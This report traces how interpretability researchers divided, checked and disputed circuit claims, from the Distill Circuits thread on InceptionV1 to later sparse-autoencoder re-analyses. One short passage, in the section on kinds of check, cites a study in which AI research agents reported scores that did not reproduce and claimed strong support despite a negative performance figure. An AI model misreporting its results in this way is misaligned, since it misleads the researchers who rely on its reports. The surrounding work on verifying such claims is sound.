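# Collaborative circuit research on neural networks: how groups divided work, checked results and handled disagreement, 2020–2026

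## What a circuit claim is, and what it takes to check one

Circuit research is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Circuit researchers identify the properties of an input that a network represents internally, then trace the connections through which one property influences another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out much of the vocabulary in *Zoom In*, an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and thought they understood only a small part of the network. At that rate no single team can cover a network, so groups have tried to share the work, which means building on other people's claims.

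### From neurons to circuits

A network such as InceptionV1 is a stack of layers, each with many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight learned during training, adds up the results and, in InceptionV1, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation for that input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a wheel. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations for one image are 500 numbers, which give a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted mix of neurons. In the simplest case the mix contains a single neuron, which people can call "the wheel neuron", for example. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted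 connections between them that together carry out some computation.

When OpenAI launched Microscope, a public catalogue of neuron visualisations, it gave the example of one researcher suggesting to another that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). The characters before the colon name the layer, and the number after it identifies the neuron. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in the same layer that responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The weights can represent this layout because the network has a separate weight for each position in a small patch of the image. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron raises activity in the later one, and a negative weight means that it lowers it.

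The car claim contains several claims that need different evidence. One is that neuron 4c:447 responds to cars, which a sceptic can start to check by looking at the images that activate it most. The labels "wheel" and "window" need the same kind of check. The weights between the neurons can be read directly. But "built from" also implies that the car response depends on the wheel and window signals, and most listeners will take it to mean that there are no other important inputs. Olah and colleagues argued that such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

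### Neurons with several meanings

The car example is easy to follow because each neuron in it seems to have one meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share, and when they generated images to activate the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

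Polysemantic neurons make it hard to combine one person's findings with another's. Suppose two contributors each study a neuron and find five meanings. There are then 25 possible connections between the two sets of meanings, and the LessWrong explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* points out that a single weight governs all of them. If the first neuron responds to wheels and the second to cars, among other things, a large positive weight may be there because wheels are a good sign of cars, or because one of the other 24 pairings was useful in training and the wheel–car link is a side effect. Both contributors can therefore be right about their own neurons without having found a circuit. A third neuron with five meanings raises the number of possible paths to 125.

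Olah and colleagues found one source of the trouble in the car circuit itself. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition. It lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

If features are mixtures of neurons, researchers can look for the mixtures directly by training a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network, on the activations of the first. It approximates a layer's activations x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one learned feature and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so that only a few of the many features are active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards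 Monosemanticity*, applied the method at Anthropic to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained on 8 billion sets of activations and concentrated on a run that yielded 4,096 features. Anthropic's short summary, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, lists features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In separate work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features were on average easier to interpret than neurons, according to automated scores. Learned features have since replaced neurons as the unit of study in much of the field, and the transcoders and attribution graphs of 2025 build on them.

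Using learned features instead of neurons made claims harder to check, because a neuron is part of the network itself, while a learned feature depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Two people who disagree about a feature may therefore be disagreeing about the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and found no satisfactory single measure of whether one was working. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

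### What an intervention shows, and what it misses

If a neuron is active whenever a car appears, its activity correlates with cars, but it might be responding to the road. Even a true car detector might have no effect on anything later in the network. Researchers test for an effect by intervening. As *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains, they force one part of the network to take a value it would not otherwise have and observe what changes. They may set an activation to zero, replace it with its average, or copy in its value from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. The hypothesis has to predict the outcome. If the car detector 4c:447 depends on the wheel detector 4b:373, then silencing 4b:373 should weaken 4c:447's response to photographs of cars with visible wheels and have little effect on its response to other photographs.

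Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but they can also mislead. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people. If Mary and John go to a shop together and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model supplies "Mary". Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, so it is coarser than a circuit of features. They measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, and the full model averaged 3.56. When they replaced the activations of the other attention heads with averages, leaving some other kinds of component untouched, the model kept 87% of that preference.

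Then they removed all the heads that copy the correct name to the output. The preference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Someone who tried only that intervention would have concluded that the name-copying heads hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a toy model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. A researcher who finds one circuit can reproduce the behaviour perfectly but has only half of the explanation. They therefore test for completeness by removing the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, then comparing their performance. If F is performance, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K within the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. Removing parts at random, or one class of heads at a time, produced small gaps. But Wang and colleagues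 reported that the circuit failed their hardest test, a deliberate search for damaging sets, which found gaps as large as 3.09 compared with an original performance of 3.56.

A complete circuit might still not be the only candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate every possible circuit. Several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed on the GPT-2 circuit that patching one component also measures its interactions with others, which can hide an important component or make a minor one look important. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, asks that patching restore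 the behaviour, removal destroy it, a simpler replacement preserve it, and the effect hold on new examples.

### Four kinds of check

Someone checking another person's circuit claim can choose how much of the original work to repeat, and that choice determines what they can find out.

| Check | What stays the same | What changes | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Code and model | The person running it | Code that fails, numbers that do not come back | Mistakes in the code or method, which the re-run repeats |
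| Re-implementation | Method and model | Code | Bugs in the original code, gaps in the written description | Whether the method suits the question |
| Replication on another model | Question and, as far as possible, method | Model | Whether the finding is peculiar to one network | Whether the original claim was true of its own model |
| Re-analysis | Question, usually also the model | Method | Results that come from the method and not from the network | Which of two conflicting answers is right |

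This classification is specific to this report, and published usage varies. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses "replication" for repeating a study's experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) uses "reproduction" for an exercise in which AI systems received the central claims of 16 interpretability papers but not the papers or their code. The systems had to devise their own experiments, so the exercise falls somewhere between re-implementation and re-analysis.

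Re-running an analysis takes little effort and catches more errors than one might expect. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an automated checker that found that execution failures were common. In one case, an AI research agent had reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the repeat gave 0.72. A discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, although the circuits overlapped. Another report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit even though its own performance figure was −4.2%, a contradiction that can be found without running any code. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried the seven search options in a published circuit-discovery library and found that one of them crashed in all 220 attempts on the library's own standard task.

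When a re-implementation doesn't match the original result, the cause is unclear at first, because the new code may have a bug. A match is stronger evidence than a successful re-run of the original code, because two people are unlikely to make the same programming mistake independently.

When researchers repeat a check on another model, a matching result suggests that the finding is general, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to the names in the sentence as their counterparts in GPT-2 small did. This is not evidence against the circuit in GPT-2 small, because the two models may work differently.

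Re-analysis is the most demanding of the four. In a recent example, Mahale used one model (GPT-2 small), one task (the name-completion task above) and one tool, and varied only settings that published work already uses. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that he could turn into a plain statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. These statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common. Some of the disagreement was about circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. One author's study of one small model cannot show how far the problem extends, but it shows that two careful people can disagree without either having made a mistake.

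Whether two circuits agree depends on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from different versions of one model trained on simple proofs. The circuits' attention heads overlapped heavily, but their connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Much of the agreement on heads disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

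### The questions put to each project

Three questions apply to every project in the following sections. Did the participants divide the work by neuron, family of features, model or tool, and who decided? Which of the four checks took place, who did them, and could a reader see the outcome next to the original claim? What happened when contributors disagreed?

The last question is the hardest to answer from published papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, until a third found both partly correct but not comparable because of their methods. That dispute is documented in the literature, but the paper points out that many replications, criticisms and negative results are in blog posts, social-media threads, chat servers and private correspondence,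 where outsiders seldom find them and some will vanish. The absence of a recorded disagreement may therefore mean only that a project had nowhere to record one.

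## The Distill Circuits thread, 2020–2021

The earliest of these projects began in March 2020 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for its interactive articles. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues invited readers to join what they called an open scientific collaboration. According to the project's index page, a group would try to understand each neuron and its connections in one vision model. The model, InceptionV1, has about 10,000 neurons, which the organisers considered a large number but manageable for a group.

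### The rules

Distill called the format a thread and described it as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. Articles were to be short, cover one circuit or a small family of features, and come out at an earlier stage than a normal Distill paper. Experts in adjacent fields would add critical commentary. Discussion took place in #circuits, an open channel on Distill's Slack.

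Anyone could suggest an article in the channel, and newcomers could ask there for a small project to start with. People who had already written for the thread decided whether to include a new article. If they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. Readers who spotted a mistake could open an issue on GitHub, where Distill kept the source of its articles. Anyone citing the whole thread was to list all the participants alphabetically, regardless of how much each had contributed.

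These rules departed from the journal's usual process. Distill normally handled reviews through GitHub issues and made them public when the article came out. The thread's rules didn't call for reviewers. Previous authors decided which articles to admit, and criticism was to follow in public.

The editor rule had a precedent in Distill (2018), which reported that social ties in the journal's small community created conflicts of interest and that it often had to bring in independent acting editors. The thread's rule covered only disputes about whether to include an article. A contributor who thought a published article was wrong about a neuron could open an issue or write a commentary, but nobody was assigned to decide who was right.

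Distill presented the thread format as an experiment. The editors thought it might turn out to be great or terrible, and they planned to try two threads before deciding.

### Nine articles in thirteen months

| Published | Subject | First author |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | Opening essay: the case for studying features and circuits | Olah |
| Spring 2020 | Survey of all the neurons in the first five layers | Olah |
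| 2020 | What curve detectors respond to | Cammarata |
| 8 December 2020 | Equivariance: rotated, resized or recoloured copies of one feature | Olah |
| 27 January 2021 | High-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets smooth areas | Schubert |
| 30 January 2021 | How the network builds its curve detectors | Cammarata |
| 4 February 2021 | Methods for visualising weights | Voss |
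| Early 2021 | Branch specialisation: how related neurons gather in one branch of a layer | Voss |
| 8 April 2021 | Weight banding: horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layer | Petrov |

Distill had expected short papers on individual circuits or small families of features. The two articles on curves and the one on high-low frequency detectors fit that description, but most of the other six deal with methods or with patterns across the whole network. *Branch Specialization* compares the thread's earlier work to studying tiny veins and discusses whether networks also have larger structures comparable to organs. *Weight Banding* (2021) describes a pattern so uniform that the researchers first took it for a bug.

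Several promised articles are missing from the index. Cammarata, Goh and their co-authors had planned a third article on curves, comparing them across models. *Zoom In* promised a detailed study of the circuit that recognises dog heads facing left and right, including a test of the explanation by editing the weights. Its acknowledgements also mentioned articles expected from Stefan Sietzen, a participant in the Slack channel, whom the index does not credit.

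In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk, Olah (2020) gave the team's own estimate that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. If coverage means the share of neurons understood quite well, the team understood about 850 of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and roughly a quarter of the rest. Olah also presented a full understanding of InceptionV1 as an unmet challenge and asked how it could be defined.

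### Dividing the network into families

The survey of the first five layers gave the thread a unit of work larger than the neuron. It sorts neurons into families, sets of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as a curve at different angles. Olah started the survey to make sure he had spent at least a little time on every neuron, and he drew on what the whole team had learned. To label a neuron, the researchers looked at images generated to activate it, training images that activated it, and its connections to the layers before and after.

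The survey's results were uneven. Olah and his colleagues suspected that some families were real, but said many others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. They had studied some neurons closely enough to fill an article, but had spent only a few minutes on many others. In the fifth layer, many neurons did not fit any simple description. Labels also depended on human judgement. An automated method, Net Dissect, matched one neuron most closely with cats, but the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

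Two papers then each studied one family in detail. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in the fifth layer, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) examined fifteen in the fourth. Together they covered 25 of the 1,056 neurons in the survey, or about 2%. The study of how the network builds its curve detectors included many more neurons because it traced connections back through the earlier layers, but it did this to explain the same ten.

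Grouping neurons into families saves researchers work if the members are copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that when a feature appears in several orientations, the weights that build it often rotate in the same way. For example, a high-low frequency detector combines one group of neurons that respond to fine texture with another that responds to coarse patterns. Its neighbours in the family combine the same two groups in a rotated arrangement. Someone who works out one arrangement has therefore learned most of what there is to know about the others. Olah and colleagues compared this to finding the same function repeated throughout a computer program.

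The thread's researchers also saw a risk in grouping neurons into families. One neuron in a family may have slightly different connections or an exception of its own, and a researcher who treats it as a copy of the others will miss the difference. A family can also be incomplete. Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors missing from the family that the thread had studied.

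The division also meant that each detailed study had to rely on labels for neurons outside its own family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* looked at the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the family, and found that eight of them helped to detect boundaries. This supports the idea that the network uses changes in texture to find the edges of objects. But it assumes that those eight neurons do detect boundaries, and the thread never published an article dedicated to boundary detectors. If a label in the survey was wrong, other people could repeat the mistake in their work.

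Cammarata and his co-authors first thought that studying the curve family would take a week, but it took months. They had worried that ten neurons would be too narrow a topic for a paper, and came to believe that a complete investigation would fill a book. They did not think every family needed this much study, because in their experience anyone could grasp the basics of one in seconds from the images in OpenAI Microscope. That is a reasonable way to get through 10,000 neurons, but it means that most labels would be based on a quick look.

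### Who did the work

The contribution statements at the end of the articles show how the authors divided the work, mostly within the Clarity team, OpenAI's interpretability group. Olah often made the first observation and a colleague then took over the subject. He began trying to understand neurons through their weights in 2018, and in the middle of that year he noticed that the curve neurons formed a family. Cammarata took on the curves. Olah also suggested high-low frequency detectors as a research direction, and Schubert and Voss did most of the work on them. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built software that the whole team used.

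Contributors to a single article sometimes split the work into small tasks. Schubert wrote the code that separated the weights of the high-low frequency detectors into a fine-texture part and a coarse-texture part. Voss, with help from Olah, wrote the code that tested them on artificial images, so the person testing the parts was not the one who first extracted them. For *Curve Detectors*, Olah proposed labelling images by hand, and Cammarata labelled more than 800. Goh wrote the code that used the curve neurons to trace curves in pictures.

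In other cases, the authors found it hard to separate their contributions. The curve research began as a single paper, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) notes that much of the original research was done before they decided to split it. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) started from a document in which Olah had explained the team's techniques. Voss adapted it for Distill and improved the diagrams, and the examples came from work by Cammarata, Goh, Schubert and Petrov.

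The index credits nine people. The articles list seven of them as affiliated with OpenAI: Cammarata, Carter, Goh, Olah, Petrov, Schubert and Voss, although Schubert has no listed affiliation by December 2020. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, wrote one of the notebooks for *Visualizing Weights*. Their names follow Voss's at the end of the thread's citation, despite the rule about alphabetical order.

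Interest from outside was much wider than this list suggests. The Slack workspace that hosted the channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 by January 2021. In his slides, Olah counted about 20 active participants among the more than 300 members of the #circuits channel, and about 10 researchers there, from several institutions, who were working on circuit projects. He also mentioned several unpublished drafts. Some may have appeared elsewhere, but the thread published no article led by someone outside the OpenAI group.

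We can therefore learn less from the thread about how strangers can share circuit research than its plan suggested. A team that already worked together had divided up much of the material before the first article appeared. The open channel attracted readers and led to one notebook, but there is little evidence that newcomers took over families of neurons and published their findings.

### Commentary and disagreement

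Outsiders had more influence as readers of drafts. Sietzen and another commenter, Vincent Tjeng, each gave feedback on five of the first seven articles. Tjeng and Daniel Filan pointed out several poor explanations in an earlier draft of the article on equivariance. Neuroscientists had been criticising the team's methods since before the thread began. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thanked Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about the importance of families and their failure to use tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image changes. Families and tuning curves both became central to the later articles.

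Wandell's case is unusual because the acknowledgement records his criticism and the articles show how the team responded. More often, an acknowledgement mentions only "detailed feedback", so readers can't tell whether the person disputed a claim or corrected a diagram, or whether that person was satisfied with the authors' response.

The index lists no commentary, but *Three times Distill*, an issue of the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that *Branch Specialization* carried commentary by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at Edinburgh. The commentary was part of that article and had no entry of its own.

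Distill had planned a much fuller exchange than this. Cammarata and his co-authors wrote *Curve Detectors* because interpretability researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. They hoped to persuade sceptics that curve detectors exist, or to find out more precisely where they disagreed. A sceptic's reply would have helped with the second aim, but the index contains none.

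There is no sign that anyone used the editor rule either. The index and the notes at the end of the first seven articles contain no mention of an uninvolved editor settling a dispute. The group probably didn't need the rule. The same six people, all at OpenAI, signed the first three articles, and most of them also wrote the fourth, which they were to judge as previous authors. They could settle their differences before an article reached the thread. The rule would have mattered if a group from elsewhere had submitted an article that contradicted an earlier one, but the index lists no such submission.

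### What readers could re-run

The thread did better at letting readers repeat its analyses. For both curve articles, Cammarata built software that extracted figures so readers could reproduce them in Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. *Visualizing Weights* had two notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Olah wrote one for the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, and Egan and Lim wrote the other for PyTorch, its main rival.

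Readers could re-run the Colab figures, while the PyTorch notebook was closer to a re-implementation. The article does not compare the two notebooks.

To address worries about cherry-picking, the survey of the early layers also let readers look beyond the examples its authors had chosen. Clicking on a neuron showed the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next to which it was most strongly connected. The authors published their assignment of neurons to families as data files, one for each layer, so other researchers could use the classification or propose a different one.

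People had chosen labels such as "boundary detector" by looking at images, so re-running the code could not test them. Readers also need the right version of InceptionV1, which has been trained more than once. A neuron's number identifies it only within one version, so a reader whose neuron doesn't match the published description may have loaded the wrong one. The article on equivariance, for instance, shows the first layer of a version other than the one the thread mainly studied, because that layer's weights are cleaner.

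### The end of the journal

On 2 July 2021, less than three months after the ninth article, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the announcement. The editors allowed existing threads, including Circuits, to keep adding articles, but they no longer believed in running Distill as a journal.

The most immediate reason was exhaustion among Distill's volunteer editors, several of whom burned out. In the early years they had sometimes spent more than 50 hours helping with a single article. By 2021 reviews had become slow, and the editors were unsure whether their comments were worth the wait.

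They also blamed the journal's structure. Editors mentored authors and then had to accept or reject their work. When an editor contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, accepting it created a conflict of interest. Editors' own articles caused similar problems. Few people had the skills and enthusiasm to write in Distill's style, so editors wrote a fair share of its articles, which critics saw as a kind of corruption. Distill held back several such articles that the editors thought valuable. The thread's rule about uninvolved editors was meant to handle such conflicts, but it needed volunteers with time to spare.

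The work required to produce a Distill article may also help explain why so few outsiders published in the thread. After several years, the editors concluded that the main obstacles to publishing interactive articles were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. The founders had originally assumed that researchers avoided the format because institutions did not take it seriously, and that a journal would change this. Threads were supposed to be lighter, but the published articles still contained custom diagrams and interactive figures. A researcher with a sound result about a few neurons but no web design experience would have found these hard to make.

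The editors expected most authors to self-publish in future. They doubted that journal review caught errors very effectively, and suggested concentrating reviewers' effort on controversial and important papers. In their experience, reviewers worked much harder when they thought a paper mattered and when others would treat their comments as a scientific contribution.

Distill now describes itself as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021, and its hiatus is now indefinite. The circuits thread ended with nine articles. The first paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a self-published series on language models that builds heavily on the Distill work, came out in December 2021.

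## Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors: how the thread's findings were checked

The thread based much of its case on two families of neurons in InceptionV1, the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the curve detectors, each guarding against a different mistake, and offered them as a toolkit for testing other features.

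### Testing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation guards against mistaking a correlation for a cause. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it excited the neuron. For the curve detectors, the result is always a curve. Olah's 2020 slides illustrated the method's value with neuron 4b:409. Photographs of dogs' heads activate it, but they would also do so if it detected only snouts or a type of fur found on heads. The generated image combined a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. Researchers can also generate several images at once and optimise them to differ from one another, which should expose a neuron with two equally strong preferences. However, the images produce extreme activations, and *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that a neuron could behave quite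 differently at ordinary levels.

Dataset examples, which are real images from the training data, help with that problem. Cammarata and his co-authors focused on one neuron, 3b:379, and sampled images from across its range of activation. It was active in only 11% of cases. The images that excited it most had curves like the one in its feature visualisation, while those that excited it less had curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. The images that inhibited it most had curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle.

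Cammarata also sorted images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron was strongly active, which is rare. The team estimated that most of the images that counted as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all, and attributed this partly to labelling errors. They then weighted each level of activation by its size and by how often it occurred, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They published this measure instead of a precision-recall curve, the usual way of showing how many curves a detector misses.

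The other 45% is harder to interpret. To see what had excited the neuron in a given image, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight. This showed that in pictures of clocks, which are common among the strongest examples, the neuron was responding to curves. It also revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. He had found these hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. The team concluded that 3b:379 seemed to be better than a person at spotting such curves. They may have been right, but they were using the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels meant to test it. Labels from a second person would have been a more independent check.

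Photographs do not come with measurements of the curves in them, so the team drew its own curves. Synthetic images also catch errors caused by other things that tend to appear with curves in photographs. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The team also tested angles to see whether the neurons responded to any shape pointing the right way. The neurons responded weakly when one side of the angle lined up with their preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

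Joint tuning tests whether the neurons form a family. As a researcher rotates an image that excites one curve detector, that detector's response fades and its neighbour's rises. This would not happen if the two neurons detected different things that merely looked alike. The thread's authors concluded that the ten neurons together cover every angle. However, a plot in *Curve Detectors* has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The authors attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles.

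### What the weights add

A neuron could pass all these tests while researchers still misunderstood how the network produces its response or what later layers do with it. Olah and colleagues therefore looked at the weights between small, early curve detectors and the full ones in the next layer. Each pair of neurons is connected by a 5×5 grid of weights. When both neurons respond most to similar angles, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron becomes more active when the early detector detects a matching piece of curve at each point along it. Early detectors for opposing angles inhibit the later neuron. This check could have revealed a second cause of activation unrelated to curves. The researchers saw no sign of one, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

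The team also looked at how later features use the curve detectors. The neurons that take input from them respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect. The label "curve" would have been doubtful if the detectors had mainly fed into neurons for, say, grass. Curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the team called combing. One suggestion was that combing lets the network use the same neurons to detect fur, but *Curve Detectors* lists several other explanations and does not favour any of them.

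None of the seven arguments involves switching off the curve detectors to see how this affects the circle detectors or the final classification. Olah did report such an edit elsewhere in the network, where removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the model to misclassify animals facing right.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The last argument is the most demanding because a written explanation can leave out something essential without anyone noticing, but a network built from it will then not work. Olah and colleagues called their network a clean-room reimplementation. Olah built the first version, and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*.

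A small Python program filled in the weights of a new network, with no training. The network had hundreds of neurons over five layers and around 50,000 parameters. The construction follows the sequence that the team had found in InceptionV1:

1. Start with Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles.
2. Combine them into rough line detectors.
3. Combine the rough lines into better line detectors and small, early curve detectors.
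4. Combine the lines and early curves into full curve detectors.

At each later step, the positive weights follow the outline of the new shape, connecting its detector to earlier detectors whose preferred angle matches the outline at that point. The members of a family are rotated copies of each other, so the program needs only one rule per family.

The team then drew curves with a range of radii and angles, showed them to both networks and compared the activations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across that range. The artificial neurons were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the rules leave out part of what InceptionV1 does.

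This is good evidence that the explanation contains enough to produce curve detection, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 works only in this way, since different weights could produce similar responses to the same drawings. The term "clean-room" is also loose here, because in software engineering it usually means that the people writing the new code have not seen the original, and Olah had also been the first to work out how InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons from lines and edges. A later review, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), describes the weights as both generated by a program and tuned by hand. If the authors adjusted them until the responses matched, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

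### A feature nobody had predicted

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied most of the tests used on curve detectors to the 15 neurons in the high-low frequency family. Most people would guess that a vision network detects curves, so a sceptic could suspect the researchers of finding what they expected. That suspicion is weaker for high-low frequency detectors because the team had not anticipated them.

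The photographs that most activated the high-low frequency detectors often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head or the mesh of a microphone. But the neurons also responded to changes in texture where no object ended, so the simpler label "boundary detector" did not fit. For the synthetic test, Schubert varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

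The team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns, to find the two groups of earlier neurons behind these detectors, one for high frequencies and one for low. The method returns as many patterns as the user requests, whether or not they are meaningful, so the groups had to be tested separately. Voss measured their responses to single-frequency images at different rotations. Each group responded to the frequencies expected from its label, and rotation made little difference to either.

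One exception was neuron 181 in the earlier layer conv2d2, which detects contrasts between textures. It should have contributed through its own spatial pattern, but its weights made it look like another high-frequency detector. InceptionV1 passes these connections through a narrow bottleneck, which might have made the two groups look tidier than they were. The team found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck, which makes that explanation less likely. The article has no handwritten version of the circuit, although *Zoom In* claimed that all seven techniques could be adapted to this family.

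### Gorton's missing curve detectors

Up to this point the OpenAI team had tested its own findings, while outsiders commented on drafts and could re-run some of the analyses. Net Dissect, an automated labelling method, provided a partial independent check. According to the thread's survey, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, Net Dissect weakly linked many apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors in the curve detectors' layer to something else, often an object that such an early layer was unlikely to detect. The team kept its own labels for plausible reasons, but it was judging a disagreement about its own work.

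A more informative check came three years after the thread ended. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers covered by the survey, using 5 billion activations sampled from ten positions in each image. In the curve detectors' layer, the autoencoder could learn eight times as many features as the layer had neurons.

Before analysing the features, Gorton checked whether the model matched the one the thread had studied. InceptionV1 is available for PyTorch in Lucent, a library by Swee Kiat Lim, who had co-written one of the thread's notebooks. Gorton compared this version with the TensorFlow original, found small differences in a normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour, and submitted a correction. Anyone who had checked the thread's claims with the uncorrected version might have mistaken a software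 fault for an error in the claims.

Gorton then repeated the synthetic-curve test on both the original neurons and the learned features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to angles in the gaps, which no single neuron had covered. One double curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into two ordinary curve features and one double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger, which was consistent with this suspicion.

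The repeated test confirms that the thread's neurons detect curves. The re-analysis weakens the claim that these ten neurons form a complete family, because it found curve features that the network represents only as combinations of neurons. It is also relevant to the high-low frequency work, which relied on the survey's labels for boundary detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used four neurons to illustrate object boundaries. One of them, 3b:376, appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, so its label was broadly correct but too coarse.

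Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples instead of a systematic count. In the two deepest of the five layers, the autoencoders covered only one branch each, on the assumption that features would stay within a branch. Later experiments across all branches showed that many do not. Curve features were among the most concentrated in a single branch, and the most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight in one branch, which agrees with the thread's work on branch specialisation. This check came from someone outside the original team but in contact with it, as Olah gave feedback on the paper.

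### One curve feature or many?

In *Structuring Sparsity*, a more recent re-analysis, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether it makes sense to count curve detectors. Sparse autoencoders assign each feature a single direction, but some properties, such as the angle of a curve, vary continuously. A network might represent all the angles together as points on a manifold, in the simplest case a smooth loop in activation space. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would have to break the loop into separate directions.

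Their alternative, a block-sparse featuriser, groups directions into blocks and approximates the activations x as Σ z_g D_g, summed over the few active blocks. D_g is a small set of directions in block g, and z_g gives the position within that block. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can show which version is present, such as a curve at 30 degrees instead of 60.

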